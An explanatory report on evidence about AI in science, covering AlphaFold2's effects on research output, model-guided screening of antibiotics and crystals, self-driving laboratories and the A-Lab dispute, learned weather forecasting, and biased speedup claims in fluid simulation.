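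NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) suggests that a structure is probably not enough to start a drug project, because researchers first need evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease. Researchers established early on that HIV could not reproduce without an enzyme called HIV-1 protease. They published its structure in 1989 and used the shape of its binding site to design molecules that would block it. US regulators approved the first such drug in 1995. AlphaFold2, by contrast, supplied structures for a huge number of proteins whose role in disease is unknown. The paper describes its result as consistent with such a bottleneck. If that is right, drug tests on these proteins should start to rise as new papers on their role in disease accumulate. Any effect on approved drugs would come later, after clinical trials.

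### What AlphaFold2's users produced

David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson of Innovation Growth Lab tracked papers and the people who wrote them, rather than proteins as Hill and Stein did. They assembled about 5 million documents, mostly academic papers, and linked them to patents, clinical articles and deposited protein structures. Starting from three core AlphaFold2 publications, they found nearly 41,000 papers that cite one of them directly and about 640,000 more connected through a chain of citations.

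The study compared research that built on AlphaFold2 with ordinary structural biology and with research that built on other highly cited advances: other AI methods, protein prediction without AI, and other new methods in structural biology. These extra groups are useful because early adopters of any new method may differ from their colleagues. For individual researchers and laboratories, the study used difference-in-differences around their first citation of AlphaFold2, after matching them to others with a similar field, location and publication record.

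| Outcome | AlphaFold2 compared with ordinary structural biology | Other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | Researchers +2.5%, laboratories +5.1% | Mostly similar |
| Citations received | Researchers +8%, laboratories +10% | Mostly smaller gains |
| Novelty of deposited structures | Higher on several measures | Weaker or mixed |
| Citations in clinical articles | Papers about twice as likely to get one, no clear change for researchers or laboratories | About half the effect for papers using other AI or protein prediction methods |
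| Citations in patents | Papers +37%, researchers +23%, laboratories +34% | Broadly similar |

The gain in papers is small, one extra for a researcher who would otherwise have published 40. Laboratories that used AlphaFold2 as a method, rather than just mentioning it, published 11.5% more, and none of the other advances showed a comparable gain. However, Innovation Growth Lab reran the comparison with false, earlier adoption dates and found that publication counts were already diverging before scientists adopted the tool, so the figures for papers are the least reliable in the table.

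The clinical result is harder to interpret. The comparison of papers, which adjusts for who wrote them, suggests that a scientist's AlphaFold2 papers get more clinical citations than the same scientist's other papers. Yet scientists who adopted the tool did not get detectably more clinical citations overall. They may have used AlphaFold2 on projects that were already closer to medicine, or there may have been too few clinical citations to detect a change, since only 267 clinical articles cite papers that build directly on AlphaFold2.

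The higher novelty may be a selection effect, since scientists with unusual proteins have more reason to use AlphaFold2. The patent count is also uncertain, because the full report gives 100 patents that cite papers building directly on AlphaFold2, while the summary published on the same day lists 607.

Google DeepMind supported the study and has an obvious interest in the result, although Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. The researchers picked the final list of comparison papers by hand, which left room for judgement. But they also published several findings that don't particularly favour AlphaFold2, such as that other advances had a similar patent advantage.

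### Which scientists gained

Yu found that AlphaFold2, although free, most helped the structural biologists who were already ahead. After AlphaFold2 was released, the citation gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened. Highly cited scientists were also twice as likely to incorporate the tool successfully into their research. As a group, structural biologists published 4% more papers in high-impact journals.

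This result may be fragile, because Innovation Growth Lab describes a 2024 version of Yu's study as finding the opposite, that AlphaFold2 narrowed the citation gap within structural biology. The two versions may measure the gap differently.

*AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found gains for lower-ranked universities. The study tracked 500 universities' share of the papers in 17 leading journals and divided the universities into four groups that had each produced a quarter of those papers between 2013 and 2018. The top group contained 12 universities and the bottom group 364. In protein research outside structural biology, the bottom group's share rose from 26% to 30% in the two years after AlphaFold2. The shares did not change in less prestigious journals, or among papers unrelated to proteins in the leading journals.

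Within structural biology, the timing makes it harder to credit AlphaFold with the gain. The bottom group's share rose from about 24% to nearly 29% in the two years after the first AlphaFold won its contest in 2018, and by only about one more percentage point by 2023. Most of the gain came before DeepMind released AlphaFold2's predictions. The first version was much less accurate and seems unlikely to have changed who published in top journals so quickly. The spread of better electron microscopes is another possible explanation. The timing is more convincing for the rest of protein research, where nothing changed until after AlphaFold2.

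Yu's findings and those of Divakaruni and colleagues can both be true, because one study compares scientists and the other compares universities. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of papers in leading journals for a famous university and a lesser-known one, each with one highly cited scientist and one less-cited scientist.

| | Before AlphaFold2 | After AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous university, highly cited scientist | 6 | 7 |
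| Famous university, less-cited scientist | 2 | 2 |
| Lesser-known university, highly cited scientist | 3 | 5 |
| Lesser-known university, less-cited scientist | 1 | 1 |

The lesser-known university's share rises from 4 papers in 12 to 6 in 15, or from 33% to 40%. But the two highly cited scientists wrote all the extra papers, so the gap between scientists grew. AlphaFold2 may have worked like this if it replaced expensive equipment that famous universities already had, but still took skill to use well. Neither study tests this explanation. A test would need data on both the earlier citations and the university of each scientist, to show whether less-cited scientists at lower-ranked universities gained anything.

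### Why the predictions spread so widely

DeepMind released its predictions in a free database, which more than 3 million people in 190 countries have used, according to Semafor's *Google’s biology tool ‘revolutionized science’* (2025). Other researchers adapted AlphaFold2's code, for example to make ColabFold, a version that runs on modest hardware. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, but Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

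Innovation Growth Lab suggests that free access to AlphaFold2 made it cheaper and less risky to study unfamiliar proteins, and Divakaruni and colleagues see free access as central to the gains at lower-ranked universities. Both ideas are plausible, but everyone got free access at the same time, so there is no comparison group of scientists who had to pay. If Yu is right that highly cited scientists made better use of AlphaFold2, free access was not enough to spread the benefits evenly.

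It helped that many biologists were ready to use the predictions. Pauli's team had already found Bouncer and shown that it mattered, so a structure for Tmem81 could suggest an experiment straight away. Biologists could also open predicted structures in software they already had, because these consist of atomic coordinates, like experimental structures, and they could use the confidence scores to see which parts to be careful with. Drug researchers had the same free database, but for most of the newly predicted proteins they probably still had no good reason to think that a drug acting on the protein would treat a disease.

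## Choosing which molecules and materials to test

Drug researchers who know which protein to target still have to find a molecule that acts on it. Chemists could make billions of molecules, but a laboratory can test only a tiny share of them. Materials scientists have the same problem when they look for a better catalyst or battery material.

Specialised AI can help researchers decide which molecules and materials to test. Researchers train a model on candidates already tested, and it learns which features tend to go with success. The model then scores untested candidates, and the laboratory tests the highest-scoring ones first. Since the laboratory still measures every result it relies on, the model can be useful even if most of its suggestions fail, as long as they succeed more often than the candidates researchers would otherwise have picked.

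### What a better ranking is worth

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 100 have the wanted property, and can run only 100 tests. If it picks molecules at random, its hit rate, the share of tested candidates that have the property, should be about 1%, so it can expect one hit. If a model ranks the molecules and 10 of its top 100 have the property, testing those 100 gives ten hits. If the laboratory needs only one hit, the ranking lets it stop after about 10 tests on average instead of about 100.

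When hits are rarer, a better ranking can determine whether the project finds any. If only 10 of the 10,000 molecules work, 100 random tests have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. With a tenfold better ranking, each test has a 1% chance of success, and the chance of at least one hit rises to about 63%.

The advantage of ranking shrinks as the testing budget grows, because a laboratory that could test all 10,000 molecules would find every working one regardless of the order. A good ranking can also miss many working molecules. In the first example, 90 of the 100 are ranked below the top 100, and the best one may be among them.

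### When to stop testing

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, built an economic model of this kind of search. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success, *q*. Each test costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what a success is worth. The laboratory works down the list from the highest *q* and stops when it finds a success or when the next candidate's *q* is lower than *c*. The expected profit, again as a fraction of the value of a success, is:

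expected profit = sum over all planned tests of (chance that every earlier test failed) × (*q* − *c*)

Suppose a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $10,000, so *c* is 1%. The four best candidates have success probabilities of 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.5%. The laboratory should be willing to test the first three but not the fourth, because a 0.5% chance of $1 million is worth only $5,000. This plan has a 16% chance of success and takes 2.8 tests on average.

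A better predictive model might rank different molecules highest, with success probabilities of 30%, 3%, 0.4% and 0.1% for the top four. Only the first two are now worth testing. The chance of success doubles to 32%, and the average number of tests falls to 1.7.

Better predictions can also lead to more testing. A laboratory that previously had no candidates worth testing at $10,000 each might have twenty with a better model. So a rise in the number of experiments does not show that AI has failed to reduce the work needed for each discovery.

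In their later chapter, Agrawal and colleagues use a simpler version in which every test has the same chance of success, γ. The search then takes 1/γ tests on average, which gives the 10 and 100 tests in the first example.

The speed of each test affects how a laboratory should use the ranking. If a test takes six months, trying ten candidates one after another could take five years. Testing all ten at once takes six months, but the laboratory pays for all of them even if the first would have worked. Faster tests shorten the wait between candidates, which makes it more attractive to test one at a time and stop at the first success. Agrawal and colleagues argue that predictions and testing capacity are complements, so laboratories may miss much of the gain from AI unless they also invest in testing.

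The basic model leaves out differences in the value of successes and the possibility of false positives, both of which matter in practice. Laboratories may also want to test an unpromising candidate because the result would improve later predictions. The economists treat this motive as an extension of the model.

Following Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, they also suggest that this approach suits problems with a huge number of candidates, plenty of data and a clear measure of success.

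### Antibiotics from halicin to generated molecules

Antibiotic research fits these conditions well, because a simple test shows whether a molecule stops bacteria growing. The best-known early success was halicin, which Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) described in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*. They tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 stopped its growth. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank about 6,000 molecules from a collection of approved and experimental drugs. They then tested the 99 top-ranked molecules, and 51 stopped *E. coli* growing. One was halicin, which other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment. It also worked against infections in mice.

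The hit rate rose from 5% in one collection of molecules to 52% among those chosen from another. The team did not test a random sample of the second collection, so the ranking may not have improved the hit rate tenfold. They did test 63 of its lowest-ranked molecules, and only two worked. This shows that the ranking separated good candidates from bad ones, but not how much better it was than choosing at random.

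Antibiotics that resemble known ones are easier to find, but bacteria may already resist them. The team therefore also searched more than 100 million molecules for promising ones unlike existing antibiotics. They tested 23, and eight worked against at least one kind of bacterium.

Later work used generative models, which propose molecules that may never have existed. Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for designing and validating easily synthesizable and structurally novel antibiotics*, looked for molecules that would kill *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, targeted gonorrhoea and *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two of the molecules they designed reduced infections in mice.

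| How researchers chose the molecules | Tested | Worked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes and colleagues, first screen without a model | 2,335 | 120 | 5% |
| Stokes and colleagues, top of the ranked drug collection | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| Stokes and colleagues, bottom of the same ranking | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Stokes and colleagues, molecules unlike known antibiotics | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Swanson and colleagues, generated molecules | 58 | 6 | 10% |
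| Krishnan and colleagues, generated molecules | 24 | 7 | 29% |

The rows from different teams can't be used to rank the models, because the bacteria and the definitions of a hit differ. Generated molecules also have no natural base rate, since nobody pays chemists to make random new ones. Still, the hit rates suggest that researchers can now find active molecules with a few dozen tests, while an ordinary screen needs hundreds or thousands.

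Making the molecules that a model generates is often the slow step. According to MIT's account of the 2025 work, Krishnan's team shortlisted about 170 designs but could get only 24 made. Swanson's team avoided much of this problem by limiting its model to ingredients that a supplier had in stock and reactions known to work. The supplier made 58 of the 70 molecules the team ordered.

### GNoME's list of predicted crystals

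Materials scientists have used a similar approach to look for new crystals. The largest effort is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) presented in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. GNoME looks for crystals that should be stable, meaning in practice that no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Researchers can calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory, a standard approximation from quantum physics, but doing so for every conceivable crystal would take far too long.

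GNoME's neural network learned to estimate these energies from earlier calculations. Over several rounds, the team used it to pick out promising crystals, ran the full calculation on those, and added the results to the training data. For candidates made by altering known crystals, the share that the calculations confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

The team reported 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those already known. Many were less stable than other new entries, so the final list contained 381,000. Before this, researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals.

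GNoME's 80% hit rate and halicin's 52% measure different things. Stokes and colleagues checked in the lab whether bacteria stopped growing, while a GNoME crystal counted as a hit if a slower computer method also predicted that it would be stable. Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, equivalent to about 0.2% of a list of 381,000. Most of the others are untested rather than failed, but their number is weak evidence of how many new materials people can make.

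In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. However, they thought the method was promising and the proposed compositions were generally plausible.

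GNoME ranks crystals by predicted stability, which doesn't show whether they are useful. An engineer looking for a battery material cares about how well it conducts ions, what it costs and whether a factory can make it. A list of stable crystals gives that engineer more candidates, but the share that would make good battery materials could be as low as before. A second model that predicts conductivity could narrow the list, provided that the crystals on it are real.

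Finding out whether predicted materials are real takes laboratory work. In the abstract for a September 2026 talk at the Acceleration Consortium in Toronto, Artem Mishchenko of Google DeepMind called the step from digital prediction to physical material the primary bottleneck. Automated laboratories are one way to ease it.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, a model picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: automated instruments, AI that plans the experiments, and software that coordinates the two. A self-driving laboratory can redo its ranking of candidates after every test, whereas the halicin team ranked its candidates and then tested the top of the list.

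Most of these laboratories use a method called Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the best temperature for baking a solar cell film. Films baked at 100, 150 and 200 degrees turned 10%, 14% and 12% of the light into electricity. A statistical model fits a curve through these results and estimates how uncertain the curve is at every other temperature. It may predict a peak near 165 degrees, but its prediction for 250 degrees will be very uncertain because that is far from any tested temperature.

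A second formula then weighs a possible experiment's predicted result against how much researchers could learn from it. The next experiment might be at 165 degrees and a later one at 250. A person could work this out with a pencil for one setting, but choosing the next experiment is much harder with four ingredients and three settings to vary at once.

These laboratories can speed up research by using robots to run more experiments per day and a model to reach the goal in fewer experiments. Lee and colleagues caution that the first generation mostly works on narrow problems and is hard to adapt to others.

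### How the comparison changes the speedup

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how many experiments the models save. The main measure is the acceleration factor, which compares the number of experiments that two methods need to reach the same result:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method ÷ experiments needed by the AI method

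The published factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tend to be higher when there are more ingredients and settings to vary, as one would expect if the models help most on problems that people and simple methods handle poorly.

The acceleration factor depends heavily on the reference method. Suppose the AI needs 20 experiments to find a good film, an experienced chemist needs 30 and random choice needs 120. The acceleration factor is 6 against random choice but only 1.5 against the chemist. The second number is more relevant to a laboratory buying the system, unless its chemists currently choose experiments at random.

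The table sorts the 33 cases that Adesiji and colleagues list by what the researchers used for comparison.

| Reference method | Cases | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| Experiments spread evenly over the possibilities | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
| Human choice | 2 | both 1.3 | 1.3 |

The groups cover different problems, so the table does not prove that evenly spread experiments are worse than random ones. But evenly spread plans have a weakness, because researchers must fix the number of experiments in advance and usually run them all. One of the two human comparisons used a simulated problem with a single temperature to choose, where experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the AI needed 10. The other compared a person with random search, not AI, and random search was faster.

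The review also describes a better comparison with humans, though it gives no acceleration factor for it. Fifty expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, using data from experiments that others had already run. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken their average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Expert knowledge may therefore be more useful than the algorithm in a very short project but less useful in a longer one.

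Even with the same reference method, the acceleration factor depends on what researchers count as success. One team looked for the toughest version of a small barrel-shaped structure and compared its AI with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The acceleration factor was 18 or 56, depending on the toughness required.

AI can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed while only slightly improving the product. After the same number of experiments, the AI's best barrel was only about 1.2 times as tough as the reference method's best. Adesiji and colleagues found that this kind of advantage usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per ingredient or setting, then declines as the slower method catches up.

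The median of 6 is a rough guide. Only seven of the 33 cases compared two sets of new physical experiments, while the rest used old data or simulations. About 60% of the self-driving laboratory studies in the review reported no such comparison, and teams with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish one. The factor usually excludes the work of building the system and deciding which range of settings to search. It also excludes any time the robots save, so the total speedup could be larger or smaller than 6.

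None of this measures how much more a whole materials laboratory discovers in a year with AI. The best-known study that claims to measure this, at a large company, cannot be relied on because its author's university has disowned it.

### What A-Lab made in 17 days

A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In November 2023 its team reported that the lab, running by itself for 17 days, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Other chemists soon questioned whether any of the compounds were new (Chemistry World, 2024).

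In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. They used a public database, the Materials Project, and checked it against Google DeepMind's data. For each compound, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it, based on similar compounds, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and measured the product with X-rays.

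Other models then identified the sample's contents from its X-ray pattern. If the target made up less than half of the sample, an algorithm searched for a better recipe. It tried to avoid ingredients that first form another stable compound with little energy left to drive the final reaction. For one calcium iron phosphate, this led to a route that raised the yield by about 70%.

Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their co-workers examined A-Lab's results in detail and concluded that it had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

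Their main objection concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. In an ordered crystal containing magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own set of positions, whereas in a disordered version the two are scattered at random over the same positions. Disorder is common in real crystals but hard to calculate, so the Materials Project lists only ordered versions. It can therefore list the ordered form of a well-known disordered compound as a material that nobody has made.

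X-rays can often distinguish the two forms, but may not when the metals have very similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases chemists should assume they have made the known compound until they have evidence for the new one. They found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36 samples that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes. Several of these were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

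They also found that the computer's interpretation of the X-ray data was very poor in 18 of the 36 cases. In eight cases, the team had fitted the data to a different structure from the one predicted, and three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. Some samples had several of these problems.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied in December 2023 to Palgrave's first criticisms. He provided more data to show that A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robots, but it does not answer the objection that the compounds were already known.

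The team published *Author Correction* (2026) more than two years after the original paper. They wrote that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also changed the paper's title from *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* to one ending in "inorganic materials". A one-line summary published with the corrected paper still refers to 41 novel compounds.

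In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Their manual reanalysis of the X-ray patterns, which referees checked, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and left four uncertain. The corrected result is 36 out of 57, or 63%. Leeman and colleagues discussed a different set of 36 samples, which included two compounds made with human help and excluded compounds that made up less than half of a sample.

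The two sides now disagree less than their headlines suggest. The corrected paper counts a compound as made if it forms in either an ordered or a partly disordered version, so A-Lab can succeed by making something already known. The two sides still disagree about whether A-Lab correctly identified particular samples. The later reanalysis deserves some weight on this question, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and did not present their own fits as final. But many of A-Lab's samples also contained large amounts of other products and would need more work before anyone could use them.

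The corrected results are still useful evidence about automation. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% produced their target. Models that imitated published recipes accounted for 30 of the 36 targets made, and the other six required the algorithm that learned from failed experiments. The study did not compare A-Lab with human chemists or random recipes, so it gives no acceleration factor.

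The stability predictions did not account for reaction speed, and 11 of the 17 compounds that A-Lab could not make involved reactions that were too slow under its conditions. The team later made two of them by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Predicted stability also did not help to tell which targets would succeed, but the team had picked only compounds that looked stable or nearly so, which left little variation to learn from. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer version of the laboratory that can handle materials that react with air and uses a language model to plan experiments.

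The problem with disorder extends beyond A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues noticed it in the small part of GNoME's list that they examined. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found it again with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals. To demonstrate the model, researchers had made a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Juelsholt concluded that it was a known disordered compound already in MatterGen's training data.

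This mistake is less likely with drug-like molecules. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a change in a molecule's composition usually alters its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, however, a few atoms can swap places with almost no change in the X-ray pattern. She thinks a knowledgeable person will have to check what the robots have made until AI can allow for this. Until then, faster robots will speed up the discovery of inorganic solids only if the checking can keep up.

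## Replacing slow simulations with learned models

Researchers answer some questions with a long calculation rather than a new experiment. To forecast the weather or the flow of air over a car, they usually divide space into small cells, use the laws of physics to calculate how conditions in each cell change over a short time, and repeat this many times. A large simulation can take hours on a supercomputer.

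Researchers can speed up a slow calculation by training a neural network on examples of its inputs and outputs. The network then approximates the answer for a new input in a fraction of the time. It can at best match the original calculation's accuracy, but a network trained on records of what really happened can be more accurate as well as faster, as in weather forecasting.

### How GraphCast forecasts the weather

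The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes some of the world's most accurate forecasts. Its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), takes about an hour on a supercomputer to produce a detailed ten-day forecast. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents a Google DeepMind model that produces a somewhat coarser ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip.

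GraphCast covers the globe with about a million grid points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. At each point, 227 numbers describe the weather, including temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere. GraphCast takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the newest input for the next, producing a ten-day forecast in 40 steps.

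The developers trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physical model. They adjusted the network to reduce its average squared error. At first they measured this error over a single step, and by the end over 12 steps in a row, which improved longer forecasts. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips.

In a test on weather from 2018, GraphCast had lower error than the main single forecast from the IFS on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere.

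Part of this advantage could have come from blurring. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the two outcomes, which spreads the storm across both paths. GraphCast's longer-range forecasts are blurred in this way, while those of the IFS are not. When Lam and colleagues blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88% of the combinations.

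### ECMWF's own AI forecasts

ECMWF now runs a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. The first version, launched in February 2025, makes one forecast at a time. ECMWF (2025) reported that this version beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July 2025 the centre added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the forecast is. An ECMWF newsletter reports that both versions beat their IFS counterparts on most variables.

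*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model takes two and a half minutes to produce a ten-day forecast on one graphics chip. Training took about three days on a supercomputer. These figures exclude the time needed to produce the training data and to estimate the current weather, from which each forecast starts.

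In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a second version of AIFS that also forecasts ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that, in tests against buoy and satellite measurements, a version of AIFS with waves had about 10% less error in medium-range wave height than ECMWF's physical wave model. Its six-day forecast was about as accurate as the physical model's five-day forecast.

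### Extreme weather and the need for physical models

Learned models have been weaker on rare events. Moldovan and colleagues found that an early version of AIFS predicted too much light rain, too little heavy rain, and sometimes negative rainfall. They fixed the negative values and most of the excess drizzle by building limits into the network. The shortage of heavy rain may come partly from blurring and partly from AIFS's coarser grid.

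Researchers disagree about how well AI models predict record-breaking weather. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, while the IFS did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models struggle to predict conditions beyond those in their training data.

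Blurring is another possible explanation. Suppose a town's record high is 40 degrees, and next Tuesday has a 75% chance of a high of 36 and a 25% chance of a high of 44. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 38. If the temperature reaches 44, that forecast will be six degrees too low, even though it was the best one under that rule. A single run of a physical model would show either 36 or 44, so it would sometimes predict a new record. An ensemble avoids the problem because a quarter of its forecasts can show 44.

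*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts using land temperatures from 2022. Google's WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble by 24% on a standard score for predicting record heat three days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction closed much of that gap, lowering the IFS figure to between 9% and 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities than the corrected IFS.

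Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and got less uniform results. On record heat, the AI ensembles beat the IFS by 18% to 34% two days ahead, but by only 2% to 10% ten days ahead. On record wind, three of them did better than the IFS and a small, low-compute one did much worse. For WeatherNext 2, almost all of the two-day gain on heat came from fewer false alarms rather than better forecasts of the records that happened. The ranking also depended on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts were scored against. With ECMWF's operational data instead of ERA5, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage on heat that only just broke a record.

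The evidence on heat is now fairly good for AI ensembles, although both studies cover a single year. Wind is less settled.

AIFS replaces the physical calculation that runs the forecast forward in time, but it still depends on physical models. Its developers trained it on data made partly with them, and each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a short physical forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that aims to remove this dependence by forecasting directly from observations. The centre is now bringing that system into real-time use.

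### Forces between atoms

Chemists have a similar problem on a much smaller scale. To simulate a liquid, they calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and repeat, often millions of times. Density functional theory, the quantum approximation that GNoME's energy estimates imitate, calculates these forces well but becomes very slow for large systems. In its usual form, doubling the number of atoms means each step takes about eight times as much computation.

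A neural network can learn the forces on atoms from quantum calculations on small groups of atoms. Because the force on an atom depends mostly on its neighbours, doubling the number of atoms only about doubles the computation. Deep Potential is a well-known model of this type. In a 2018 test on liquid water, its forces differed from the quantum ones by about 0.04 electronvolts per ångström, a few percent of the typical force on an atom. In 2020 its developers used a supercomputer to simulate more than 100 million atoms, covering over a nanosecond of motion per day. Direct quantum simulations rarely go beyond a few thousand atoms.

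A network with a small average error can still produce unreliable simulations. Over millions of steps, the atoms may reach an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the predicted forces can be badly wrong. The network also reproduces the errors of the quantum approximation it learned from.

### Unfair comparisons in fluid simulation

Claims of huge speedups are common in research on fluids. Fluid motion follows partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether these speedup claims were based on fair comparisons.

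They searched the publications of researchers in the field and the papers that cited two key articles, up to April 2023. They kept 82 papers that used machine learning to solve a fluid equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They left out work on weather and climate, and on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique already known to be slower than standard methods for this task.

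Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if the two methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard method was efficient for the problem. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one of these conditions, 14 met both, and two were uncertain.

Comparing a learned model with a more accurate simulation can greatly exaggerate the model's speedup. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01% of the right answer, but only one second to get within 1%. A network that gets within 1% in half a second is twice as fast as the standard program at the same accuracy, but appears 200 times as fast when compared with the 100-second run.

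McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons against stronger standard methods, and the standard methods did better in seven. The table gives five of the ten.

| Learned method | Original claim | Against a stronger standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
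| Learned corrections to a coarse flow simulation | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The rerun comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on simple problems, so they are not a random sample. The two researchers also had to judge which standard methods were efficient. They invited every paper's authors to point out mistakes, and changed six of the 76 ratings in response. Six of the 15 replies disagreed with them.

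Failures may also go unpublished. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones.

### Replies and later audits

In the 2025 essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recounts how others in the field responded. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, had reached similar conclusions and moved from these equations to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems.

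*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) gives Brandstetter some support. It compared learned models with well-chosen standard methods on underground flow, swirling fluid and the air around vehicles. The learned models ran faster in all three cases when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but the standard methods did better in all three when the task required high accuracy. For vehicles, the network saved time by predicting only the surface pressure, whereas the standard method had to solve for all the surrounding air.

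Huang and Stuart deliberately ignored the cost of training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, included it by calculating how many runs a learned model needs before it saves anything:

break-even number of runs = (cost of training data + cost of training) ÷ (cost of a standard run − cost of a network run)

They applied this to an example from the original paper on the Fourier neural operator. The network took 0.005 seconds per run, 440 times as fast as the standard method's 2.2 seconds. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. The project needed 30,000 runs, which would have taken about 18 hours with the standard method, so the whole job was only 1.5 times as fast with the network. The network began to save time after about 20,000 runs.

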